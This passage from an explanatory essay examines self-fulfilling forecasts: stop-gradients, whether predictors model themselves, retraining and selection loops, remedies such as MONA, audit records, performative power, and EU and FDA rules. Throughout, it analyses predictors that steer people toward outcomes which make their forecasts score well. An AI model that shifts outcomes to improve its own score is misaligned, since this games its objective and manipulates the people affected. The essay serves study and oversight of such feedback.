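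A different scoring rule can shrink the gap if there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half, and an AI model trained with such a rule might forecast badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same precision has this defect, and that no rule can achieve arbitrary precision with three outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the forecaster would favour the highest or lowest fixed point, so in the bank example it would forecast roughly 10 or 90 per cent and never 50.

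### The stop-gradient

In a comment on *Defining Myopia*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks for something stricter than absolute myopia. He wants an objective that depends on the system's output and completely disregards the output's consequences. Someone points out in reply that any goal about the world can become a goal about outputs if we score each output by its expected consequences. Hubinger answers that the score must not be calculated through the consequences at all.

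A stop-gradient applies this idea to training. The expected squared error can also be written as q − 2pq + p². The forecast p affects the error directly, and it affects it indirectly because q = f(p). The slope of the error with respect to p therefore has two parts:

2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) × f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the depositors' response. An algorithm that follows the whole slope downhill ends near 0.3 or 99.7 per cent. A stop-gradient tells the software to use the actual value of q but treat it as a constant when calculating the slope. Only 2(p − f(p)) remains, which is zero at the fixed points and nowhere else. At a forecast of 10 per cent, for example, the direct part is zero and the indirect part is 0.8 × 0.52, or about 0.42. An algorithm that follows the whole slope keeps lowering the forecast, while one with a stop-gradient leaves it at 10 per cent.

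Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove the general result that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is a fixed point if and only if no other forecast would score better against the beliefs it produces. They model an oracle as two modules, one that predicts and one that updates beliefs about the world, and show that neither can improve its own result at a fixed point. Small gradient steps that start near a fixed point converge to it if the slope of f there is below 1. In the bank example, the slope is 0.52 at 10 and 90 per cent but 1.24 at 50 per cent, so any small disturbance moves training away from 50 per cent.

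Ordinary training on recorded outcomes often has this property already, as the coin's inner step does. But Treutlein and Hudson note that some reinforcement learning methods, such as policy gradients, would follow the full gradient. A search that compared algorithms by total loss across an episode would also favour those without a stop-gradient, through the mechanism Krueger and colleagues found in outer loops.

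Treutlein and Hudson see two advantages in training an oracle with a stop-gradient. The oracle reports its real beliefs, and it does not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where training starts and how the procedure works. They still think an oracle would be safest if it predicted only things it can't influence.

### Does a predictor need a model of itself?

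Someone who wanted to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts might try to keep the predictor from knowing about itself. John Maxwell argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that predictors would lack self-awareness by default. A predictor might learn that the world contains an accurate predictor, but it would study that predictor like any other object, much as a neuroscientist has to study brains despite having one. It also could not base a forecast on its own answer, because it would not have produced that answer yet.

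Hubinger disagrees because training favours simple models. If a model has to predict its own behaviour, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its picture of the world. A simpler model would use the machinery for both, and so would identify itself with the predictor it observes. Maxwell replies that training data usually contain nothing about the model's machinery, so a model would not get this knowledge automatically.

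Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argues that if a model's forecasts affect the data used to evaluate it, training should favour models whose forecasts come true, including any that can find fixed points. He agrees that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not behave this way.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell describes ways to reach fixed points without self-knowledge. Operators might ask the same question repeatedly, while the predictor takes into account its latest published answer and people's reaction to it. The answers would keep changing until one came true. Two predictors without self-knowledge could also reach a fixed point if each learned of the other's forecasts. Demski gives the example of a person who often does what the predictor says they will do. The predictor learns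 the person's habits, the habits become more regular, and the two settle into a fixed point that neither was looking for.

Retraining leads a predictor to a fixed point even if the predictor knows nothing about the process, but self-knowledge can change how it gets there. Demski notes that a predictor that anticipated the process could reach the fixed point within its own calculations. If it searched for fixed points explicitly, it would also have to choose between them.

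### One forecast, one training run, many models

Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast p for many similar banks, records how many suffer runs, and fits the next model to those records. Under squared error, the inner step returns the observed frequency, so the next forecast is f(p).

| Round | Starting at 40% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
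| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 15 | 10% | 90% |

Both newspapers end with forecasts that match the facts and an expected error of 0.09, and neither ever published a worse forecast to improve a later one. Accuracy and myopia therefore don't determine the outcome, which also depends on earlier forecasts. For the banks, this is the difference between a one-in-ten and a nine-in-ten chance of a run. Starting forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent would end just as far apart, but more slowly.

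A proof that the inner step is myopic shows that each model is the best fit to a set of records, but it takes those records as given. In a succession of models, each model helps produce the records for the next, and the proof does not cover that influence. Fifteen such proofs would therefore show that each model is the best fit to its records, but not where the forecasts are heading.

| Scope | What myopia rules out | What can still happen |
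|---|---|---|
| One forecast | A worse forecast now for a better score later | The forecaster chooses 0.3% because it improves the current score |
| One training run with a stop-gradient | Training that rewards a forecast for its effect on the outcome | Training settles at 10% or 90%, depending on the start |
| A succession of models | Nothing further, unless the guarantee covers the records and the choice of models | Retraining goes from 40% to 10%, or selection goes from 10% to 0.3% |

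Selection creates a different problem for the guarantee. Suppose the newspaper tries forecasts of 9, 10 and 11 per cent on separate groups of banks and keeps the one with the lowest error. It will keep 9 per cent, and further rounds will move the forecast towards 0.3 per cent. Each candidate is a fixed number, produced without any looking ahead, but the comparison still favours forecasts that influence depositors in ways that lower the error.

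As with the coin, selection steers depositors but plain retraining does not. Retraining would move a newspaper from 0.3 per cent to 10 per cent, where its error is higher. Myopia in the inner step prevents one kind of steering, but not an outcome shift, even one that puts most of the banks at risk.

### Remedies and their reach

Counterfactual evaluation scores a forecast against a world that the forecast did not affect. Oesterheld and colleagues describe most earlier work on oracles as trying to remove influence altogether, for example through counterfactual evaluation. Maxwell suggests asking for a forecast of what would happen if everyone ignored both that forecast and those of any other very powerful predictors. The newspaper could approximate this by withholding a random tenth of its forecasts, then training and scoring its models only on the banks whose forecasts it withheld.

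Suppose 20 per cent of banks suffer runs when nobody publishes a forecast. Each new model will predict 20 per cent, regardless of what earlier models predicted. This protects the whole succession of models, provided that engineers also use the banks whose forecasts were withheld whenever they compare models, and that forecasts for other banks do not alarm depositors at the withheld banks.

One drawback is that the forecast becomes slightly wrong on publication, because publishing it lowers the chance of a run to about 17 per cent. Another is the loss of data. Estimating the 20 per cent to within three percentage points takes about 700 withheld banks, or 7,000 banks in all. Such forecasts can still be useful. Sempere cites a 2014 projection that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. It was a gross overestimate, but it later became known as a call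 to arms that helped to trigger the international response.

Maxwell would then ask the predictor what would happen if people took a particular action. If a decision-maker uses these forecasts to choose an action, the forecasters may have a reason to mislead. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. In a simple version for the bank example, we publish the average of two forecasts and score each forecaster on the difference between their squared errors. The noise then cancels, so neither gains just by making runs more predictable. But suppose one forecasts 10 per cent and the other 100. The average is 55 per cent, the chance of a run becomes 56 per cent, and the forecaster who said 100 wins because 56 is closer to 100 than to 10. In this version, competition does not stop a forecaster from moving the banks towards a different fixed point.

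A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the score by approved causal routes. In the coin example, it could count the direct route from the prediction to the loss and exclude the route through viewers' behaviour. The designer needs a baseline for how viewers would otherwise behave. If the baseline comes from a screen that does not respond to predictions, every round of training returns θ = 0.1. If engineers update the baseline each month from the latest records, training with this objective becomes plain retraining and θ rises to 0.143.

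Everitt and colleagues propose scoring a recommender against a user's original opinions. This is an objective of this kind, and it also needs a fixed baseline. Such a baseline reduces accuracy somewhat. With θ = 0.1 on a screen that does use predictions, the coin's expected loss is 0.234, compared with 0.230 at the stable point.

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method for agents that act in several steps. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, but not for rewards that arrive later. The overseer may look ahead when deciding what to approve. Training therefore doesn't reward an agent for setting up a later gain that the overseer would reject, but the agent may fail to learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise.

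In the bank example, an overseer could approve a forecast of 10 per cent and reject one of 90, a choice for which squared error provides no basis. The newspaper would then be openly steering depositors towards an outcome that a person had picked. MONA's guarantee applies to the training run. If the newspaper later revised its approval rules to match whatever had performed best after publication, those results would influence training again through the outer loop.

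### What a guarantee for the whole loop would have to state

A guarantee for the whole loop would have to list every procedure that chooses between models, including training, and state which outcomes each one uses. Searches over settings, online trials and a manager's decision to restore last month's model can all reward influence if they compare models on outcomes that those models affected. One such comparison can undo the effect of a stop-gradient that works perfectly during training.

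The guarantee would also need to limit how strongly predictions affect outcomes. If the slope of f were below 1 for every forecast, the bank would have only one fixed point, and retraining would reach it from any start. The slope reaches 1.24 at a forecast of 50 per cent, so the newspaper would have to state its first forecast and the fixed point it leads to. If the newspaper relied on a baseline instead, it would have to state the baseline's source and promise not to refit the baseline to records shaped by the newspaper's own forecasts.

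A guarantee about what a model is rewarded for in training does not extend to what the trained model pursues, as Demski warns in *Partial Agency*. If the model is complex enough to plan, the developer needs separate evidence of how it behaves when its forecasts can affect people, including in situations that did not come up in training.

The developer must also state how long the guarantee lasts, because people remember earlier forecasts. If years of alarming forecasts have made depositors nervous, the rate of runs at banks whose forecasts are withheld may have risen from 20 to 30 per cent. Using that rate as the baseline would hide the newspaper's part in the increase. To detect it, the newspaper would need depositors who had never seen its forecasts, who would become harder to find the longer it published.

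## What should be inspected, and who answers for it?

To back up a guarantee for its whole loop, the newspaper would have to disclose how it chooses between models and where its baseline comes from. An outside inspector needs the same information even without a guarantee, because a shift that builds up over many models may not show up in a test of any single one.

### What a test of one model can miss

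Suppose the coin platform starts with θ = 0 and retrains every month. An inspector audits each model by comparing its prediction for clips where X = +1 to the share of those clips that viewers finish.

| θ | Predicted share | Share finished | Error the audit finds | Shift caused by predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 0 |
| 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
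| 0.130 | 63.0% | 63.9% | 0.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.139 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 4.3 points |

The audit results improve as the shift grows. An inspector who tested only the last model would find it perfectly accurate, even though earlier models helped produce the behaviour it predicts.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of language models that providers serve to their customers, cites earlier research in which models that were fair at launch became unfair in use, and a one-time snapshot missed bias that built up through feedback loops. However, another study it cites found that GPT-3.5's responses on 18 managerial decision biases were largely consistent between an early and a late version.

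The same paper distinguishes two ways an audited model can change under the same name. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered. Retraining the coin model resembles product drift. If the platform instead gave high predictions more prominence, θ would stay the same but viewers would behave differently, so a file of the audited parameters would not be enough to reproduce the audit.

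A single deployment can also do harm that the usual tests miss. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies hospitals that reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone, and 70 per cent of one group of patients and 40 per cent of another survived. Without treatment, only 20 per cent of the second group would have survived. The hospital now adopts a model that correctly reports the old survival rates, and treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent. The second group therefore goes untreated, and its survival rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

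The AUC, a common measure of such models, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example it rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because withholding treatment widened the gap between the groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the AUC never falls after deployment if the treatment helps everyone.

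They also prove that a model that fits the historical data perfectly stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Checking calibration would therefore reveal the problem at first, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which 20 per cent now survive. But if the hospital retrains on the new records, the next model predicts 20 per cent for that group, and the hospital goes on denying it treatment. The new model has an AUC of 0.75 and perfect calibration, so retraining has removed the one warning sign. An inspector would need the survival records from before the first model to see that anything had gone wrong.

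These results assume that the old treatment policy ignored the feature that the model uses. They don't cover cases where doctors give more treatment to patients with a bad prognosis, which van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work.

### The records an inspector would need

A deployment history lists each model, the dates when it was in use, the users it served and the display or treatment rule that applied. An inspector can use it to see whether outcomes changed when the model changed or when the rule did. Companies often lack such a history. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) remark in *Performative Learning Theory* that historical records of predictions are usually unavailable.

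The inspector also needs the replacement criteria: the score the company uses to compare models and the users it measures that score on. Two coin platforms could both report that they "keep the model with the lowest squared error" but keep different models, because one pools its records and the other scores each model only on that model's own viewers. The inspector needs informal criteria too, such as a manager's judgement.

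The inspector should know which model was in use when each training record was created and which outcomes nobody observed. In the lending example, every recorded repayment was correct, so only a count of the applicants with no recorded outcome would have hinted that the lender was turning away good borrowers.

Even complete records do not separate changes the model caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Fybish and Susnjak call the first kind endogenous shifts and the second kind exogenous shifts. For example, a triage model may change when patients arrive at a hospital, while an ageing population changes the hospital's patients whatever software it uses. A randomly chosen comparison group that the model does not affect experiences only the exogenous shifts.

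The group has to stay apart for years because, as Fybish and Susnjak note, the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. A two-week trial before each release compares the new model with the old one, and earlier models have already influenced the people in both groups. However, a hospital could not ethically withhold a model for years if it had good reason to think the model saved lives, and might have to introduce it ward by ward instead.

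### Estimating influence from three models

If no comparison group exists, we may still be able to calculate the strength of the feedback from the sequence of models. Hardt shows how to do this with three successive models. In the retraining recursion, each change in the predictions is a fixed multiple of the previous change, and that multiple depends on the feedback.

Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the three models' predictions, written as lists with one entry per item. Multiply the two successive changes entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sum of squares of the first change:

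b = ⟨f₂ − f₁, f₁ − f₀⟩ / ‖f₁ − f₀‖².

The strength of the feedback is then β = (1 + δ)b, where δ is the penalty on large predictions. The part of the outcome that does not depend on the model is

αf* = (1 + δ)(f₁ − bf₀).

For example, take the two clips from Hardt's watch-time model, with no penalty. The first three predictions for clip A are 10, 13 and 15.7 seconds, and those for clip B are 50, 47 and 44.3. The changes are (3, −3) and then (2.7, −2.7), so

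b = (8.1 + 8.1)/(9 + 9) = 0.9.

The model-independent part is 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4 seconds for clip A and 47 − 0.9 × 50 = 2 seconds for clip B. Dividing both by 1 − β gives the stable point, which is 40 seconds for clip A and 20 seconds for clip B. After two rounds of retraining, an inspector could work out that clip A will end up ahead, although the platform still predicts almost three times as much viewing for clip B. Hardt notes that an operator could use the same calculation to go directly to the stable point.

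The formula fails if conditions change between rounds. Write aₜ for the feedback and dₜ for the model-independent part in round t, both divided by 1 + δ. The next change in the predictions is then

aₜ₊₁(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ) + (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)fₜ + (dₜ₊₁ − dₜ).

Only the first term appears when conditions are constant. The other two come from changes in the feedback and in people's tastes, and the three models alone do not show how large each term is.

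The coin example shows how misleading this can be. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the first three models have θ = 0, 0.1 and 0.13, and the formula correctly gives 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. But a platform whose predictions had no influence would produce the same three models if μ rose from 0.10 to 0.13 between the two rounds. If μ fell from 0.10 to 0.07 while ε stayed at 0.3, the models would have θ = 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the formula would give zero influence.

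The method also depends on the models still changing. Between the fifth and sixth rounds of retraining, θ changes by only 0.00024, and estimating θ with a standard error that small takes about four million viewings per round. Once the loop has settled, there is no change left to measure, so an inspector who arrives late would have to ask the platform to deploy a different model and observe what happens.

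The calculation also assumes that the platform obtained each model by refitting on the previous model's data. Suppose the platform instead selects models on separate audiences in steps of 0.01, so that θ goes from 0.143 to 0.153 and then 0.163. Because the two changes are equal, the formula gives a feedback strength of 1 instead of 0.3. An inspector therefore has to know the criteria for replacing models before using the formula.

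### How far can a platform move people?

An inspector may care less about the feedback coefficient than about how much the platform could change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this. For each action that a firm could take, such as deploying another model, they ask how far each participant's data would move from where they are now, and average over all participants. Performative power is the largest average that any available action could produce:

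P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of participants, z(u) is participant u's present data, z_f(u) is what those data would be under action f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance.

Suppose the coin platform is at θ = 0.143 and the data are each viewer's chance of finishing a clip. If the platform can choose any θ between 0 and 0.5, the largest change comes from choosing 0.5, so the platform's performative power is 0.3 × 0.357, or 10.7 percentage points. If it can change θ by at most 0.01, its performative power is 0.3 points. The measurement therefore depends on which actions the inspector considers realistic.

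Performative power helps to show where a firm could benefit from steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that it limits how much more a firm can gain by choosing models through randomised experiments or A/B tests, which reflect how people respond, than by fitting a model to existing data. If power is low, a firm that compares deployed models cannot gain much from changing people, so an inspector with little time could start with the platforms where power is high. In their theoretical market, power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user, and competition between two perfectly interchangeable services can reduce it to zero.

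Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power in online search in *An engine not a camera*. They took their question from the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. The company had moved rival services down the results and placed its own in prominent boxes. How much traffic such changes redirect was disputed.

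The researchers built a browser extension that could rearrange a search page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. If the user repeated a search, it kept the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. Almost 99 per cent of these were on Google.

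| Change to the Google page | Effect on the demoted result |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | Share of clicks falls from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% |
| First result moves down two places | Share falls by 27 points, a loss of more than half |
| Second result moves down one place | Loss of 39% |
| First result moves down one place and shopping boxes appear | Loss of 53% |
| First result moves down one place and both advertisements and boxes appear | Loss of 66% |

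The last two figures apply only to searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box. These made up 3.2 per cent of the events, so the figures are based on much less data. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but the estimate was imprecise because there were few Bing searches.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. A search engine that checked its ranking against clicks would find support for any of these orders, much as the coin platform finds its stable model accurate. The experiment still gave some evidence that Google's own order reflects relevance, since Google's usual first result drew more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there. Clicks therefore contain some information about quality, but extracting it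 requires randomising the order.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not be typical. The European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom, which makes the result more credible. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect how people behave in the next. This assumption suits a study of immediate clicks, but it excludes the slow changes in habit that retraining might build on. The researchers present their figures as a lower bound on power.

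None of these methods measures intent. Hardt's formula gives the same β whether engineers want the feedback or have never noticed it. Hardt and colleagues point out that performative power can be estimated without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. A search engine could have the same power whether it reorders results to help users or to harm a rival.

### Existing users and everyone else

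Companies usually test models on the users they already have. Rodemann and colleagues study what companies can learn from such tests about a wider population when both groups may react to the predictions. Their example is a navigation company that tries a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case their theory allows, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and make its predictions come true, while drivers elsewhere distrust it and make its predictions wrong.

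The coin example illustrates the possible error. Suppose existing viewers respond with ε = 0.3 and retraining has brought the model to θ = 0.143. The model predicts that viewers will finish 64.3 per cent of clips with X = +1, which is exactly right for existing viewers. If new viewers dislike having clips pushed at them, so that their ε is −0.3, they finish only 55.7 per cent. More data from existing viewers would make the inspector more confident in the 64.3 per cent figure, even though it is wrong for new viewers.

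Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how large the gap can be. They illustrate one with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 had at least one recorded characteristic change within 14 days. Treating those changes as responses to a model's predictions, they calculate with 95 per cent confidence that the model's error on the wider population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.30 in logarithmic loss. Of this, 0.01 comes from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the 3 per cent of people whose data changed.

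A limit of 0.30 is loose, because predicting 50 per cent for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. It is a limit for the worst case, not an estimate of what happened in Germany, where no such model was assigning people to training. In general, the more a model changes the people it learns from, the less can be learned about anyone else from its results with them. An inspector should therefore draw part of the comparison group from people who have never used the service.

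### Who must act under current law

Some of these duties already appear in legislation, mainly in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices that use AI. None of them requires proof that anyone intended to shift outcomes.

| Provision | Who must act | What it mainly regulates | Intent required? |
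|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | The model and its feedback loop | No |
| AI Act, Article 43 | Provider of a high-risk system | Changes from one version to the next | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | The organisation and its whole service | No |
| FDA change-control plans | Manufacturer of the device | Planned updates to the model | No |

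Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Providers must design these systems to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such loops. Credit-scoring models are high-risk under the Act, so a lender that trained only on the applicants it had accepted would have a feedback loop to address. Short-video recommenders are generally not high-risk under the Act.

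The wording leaves it unclear, for two reasons, whether the rule covers retraining. A provider might argue that a model does not "continue to learn" if engineers refit it each month and then freeze it. The rule also concerns biased outputs, but at a stable point the predictions are accurate. The hospital model that predicts 20 per cent survival for patients who were denied treatment because of its predictions is unfair to them, but a provider that understood bias as statistical error would not consider the model biased.

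Article 43 governs the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

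This comes close to regulating the loop, because the provider has to describe future changes before making them. Its effect depends on what the description contains. If the coin platform were subject to the rule, it might document a monthly refit on the latest records. θ could then move all the way from 0.1 to 0.143 without a new assessment, unless the assessor had asked where the refits would lead. If engineers later began comparing models on separate audiences, that change would fall outside the plan, and they would have to consider whether it was substantial.

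Neither article yet imposes duties on providers in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, explains that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. According to The National Law Review in July 2026, the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could argue that routine retraining is not a significant design change.

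Once the duties apply, providers must also monitor their systems in use. Recital 155 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning after sale. The Act also covers online trials. It exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

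The Act's ban on manipulative AI comes closer to requiring intent. It covers only techniques that are subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. These are banned if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm, even if nobody intended the harm. It would be hard to call a selected model's exaggeration "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive if nobody had noticed it.

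For the video platform, the Digital Services Act matters more. It already places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommender systems.

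This law makes the company answerable for its service as a whole, whether a shift comes from the model, the comparison of models or the display rule. But the shift must amount to one of the risks in the Act, which include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. A shift that only makes viewers easier to predict might not count as any of these. The company must keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years, which may be too short for an inspector who wants to trace a change in habits over ten years.

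Both European laws apply when a large platform contains an AI system. The Omnibus gives the European Commission the powers of a market surveillance authority under the AI Act over AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. The Commission already supervises the systemic-risk duties of these services, so one authority could examine both the model and the company's handling of it.

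In the United States, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended modifications, their likely benefits and risks, and the method for developing and testing them, which should cover how the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model, evaluates it and releases the update. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The device must keep to its intended use, which means its medical purpose, not anyone's state of mind.

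Such a plan comes closest of these provisions to inspecting the loop, since it can set out the replacement criteria and the origin of the data before the first update. The criteria can still be wrong. If the plan required only that each new model have an AUC at least as high as the last one's, the model in the hospital example would pass while more patients died. A plan that also required comparing patients' survival with that of similar patients treated without the model could catch the harm. The manufacturer would need the hospitals' cooperation to carry it out, because the FDA regulates the device, not the practice of medicine, and the hospital decides to treat only patients above 50 per cent.
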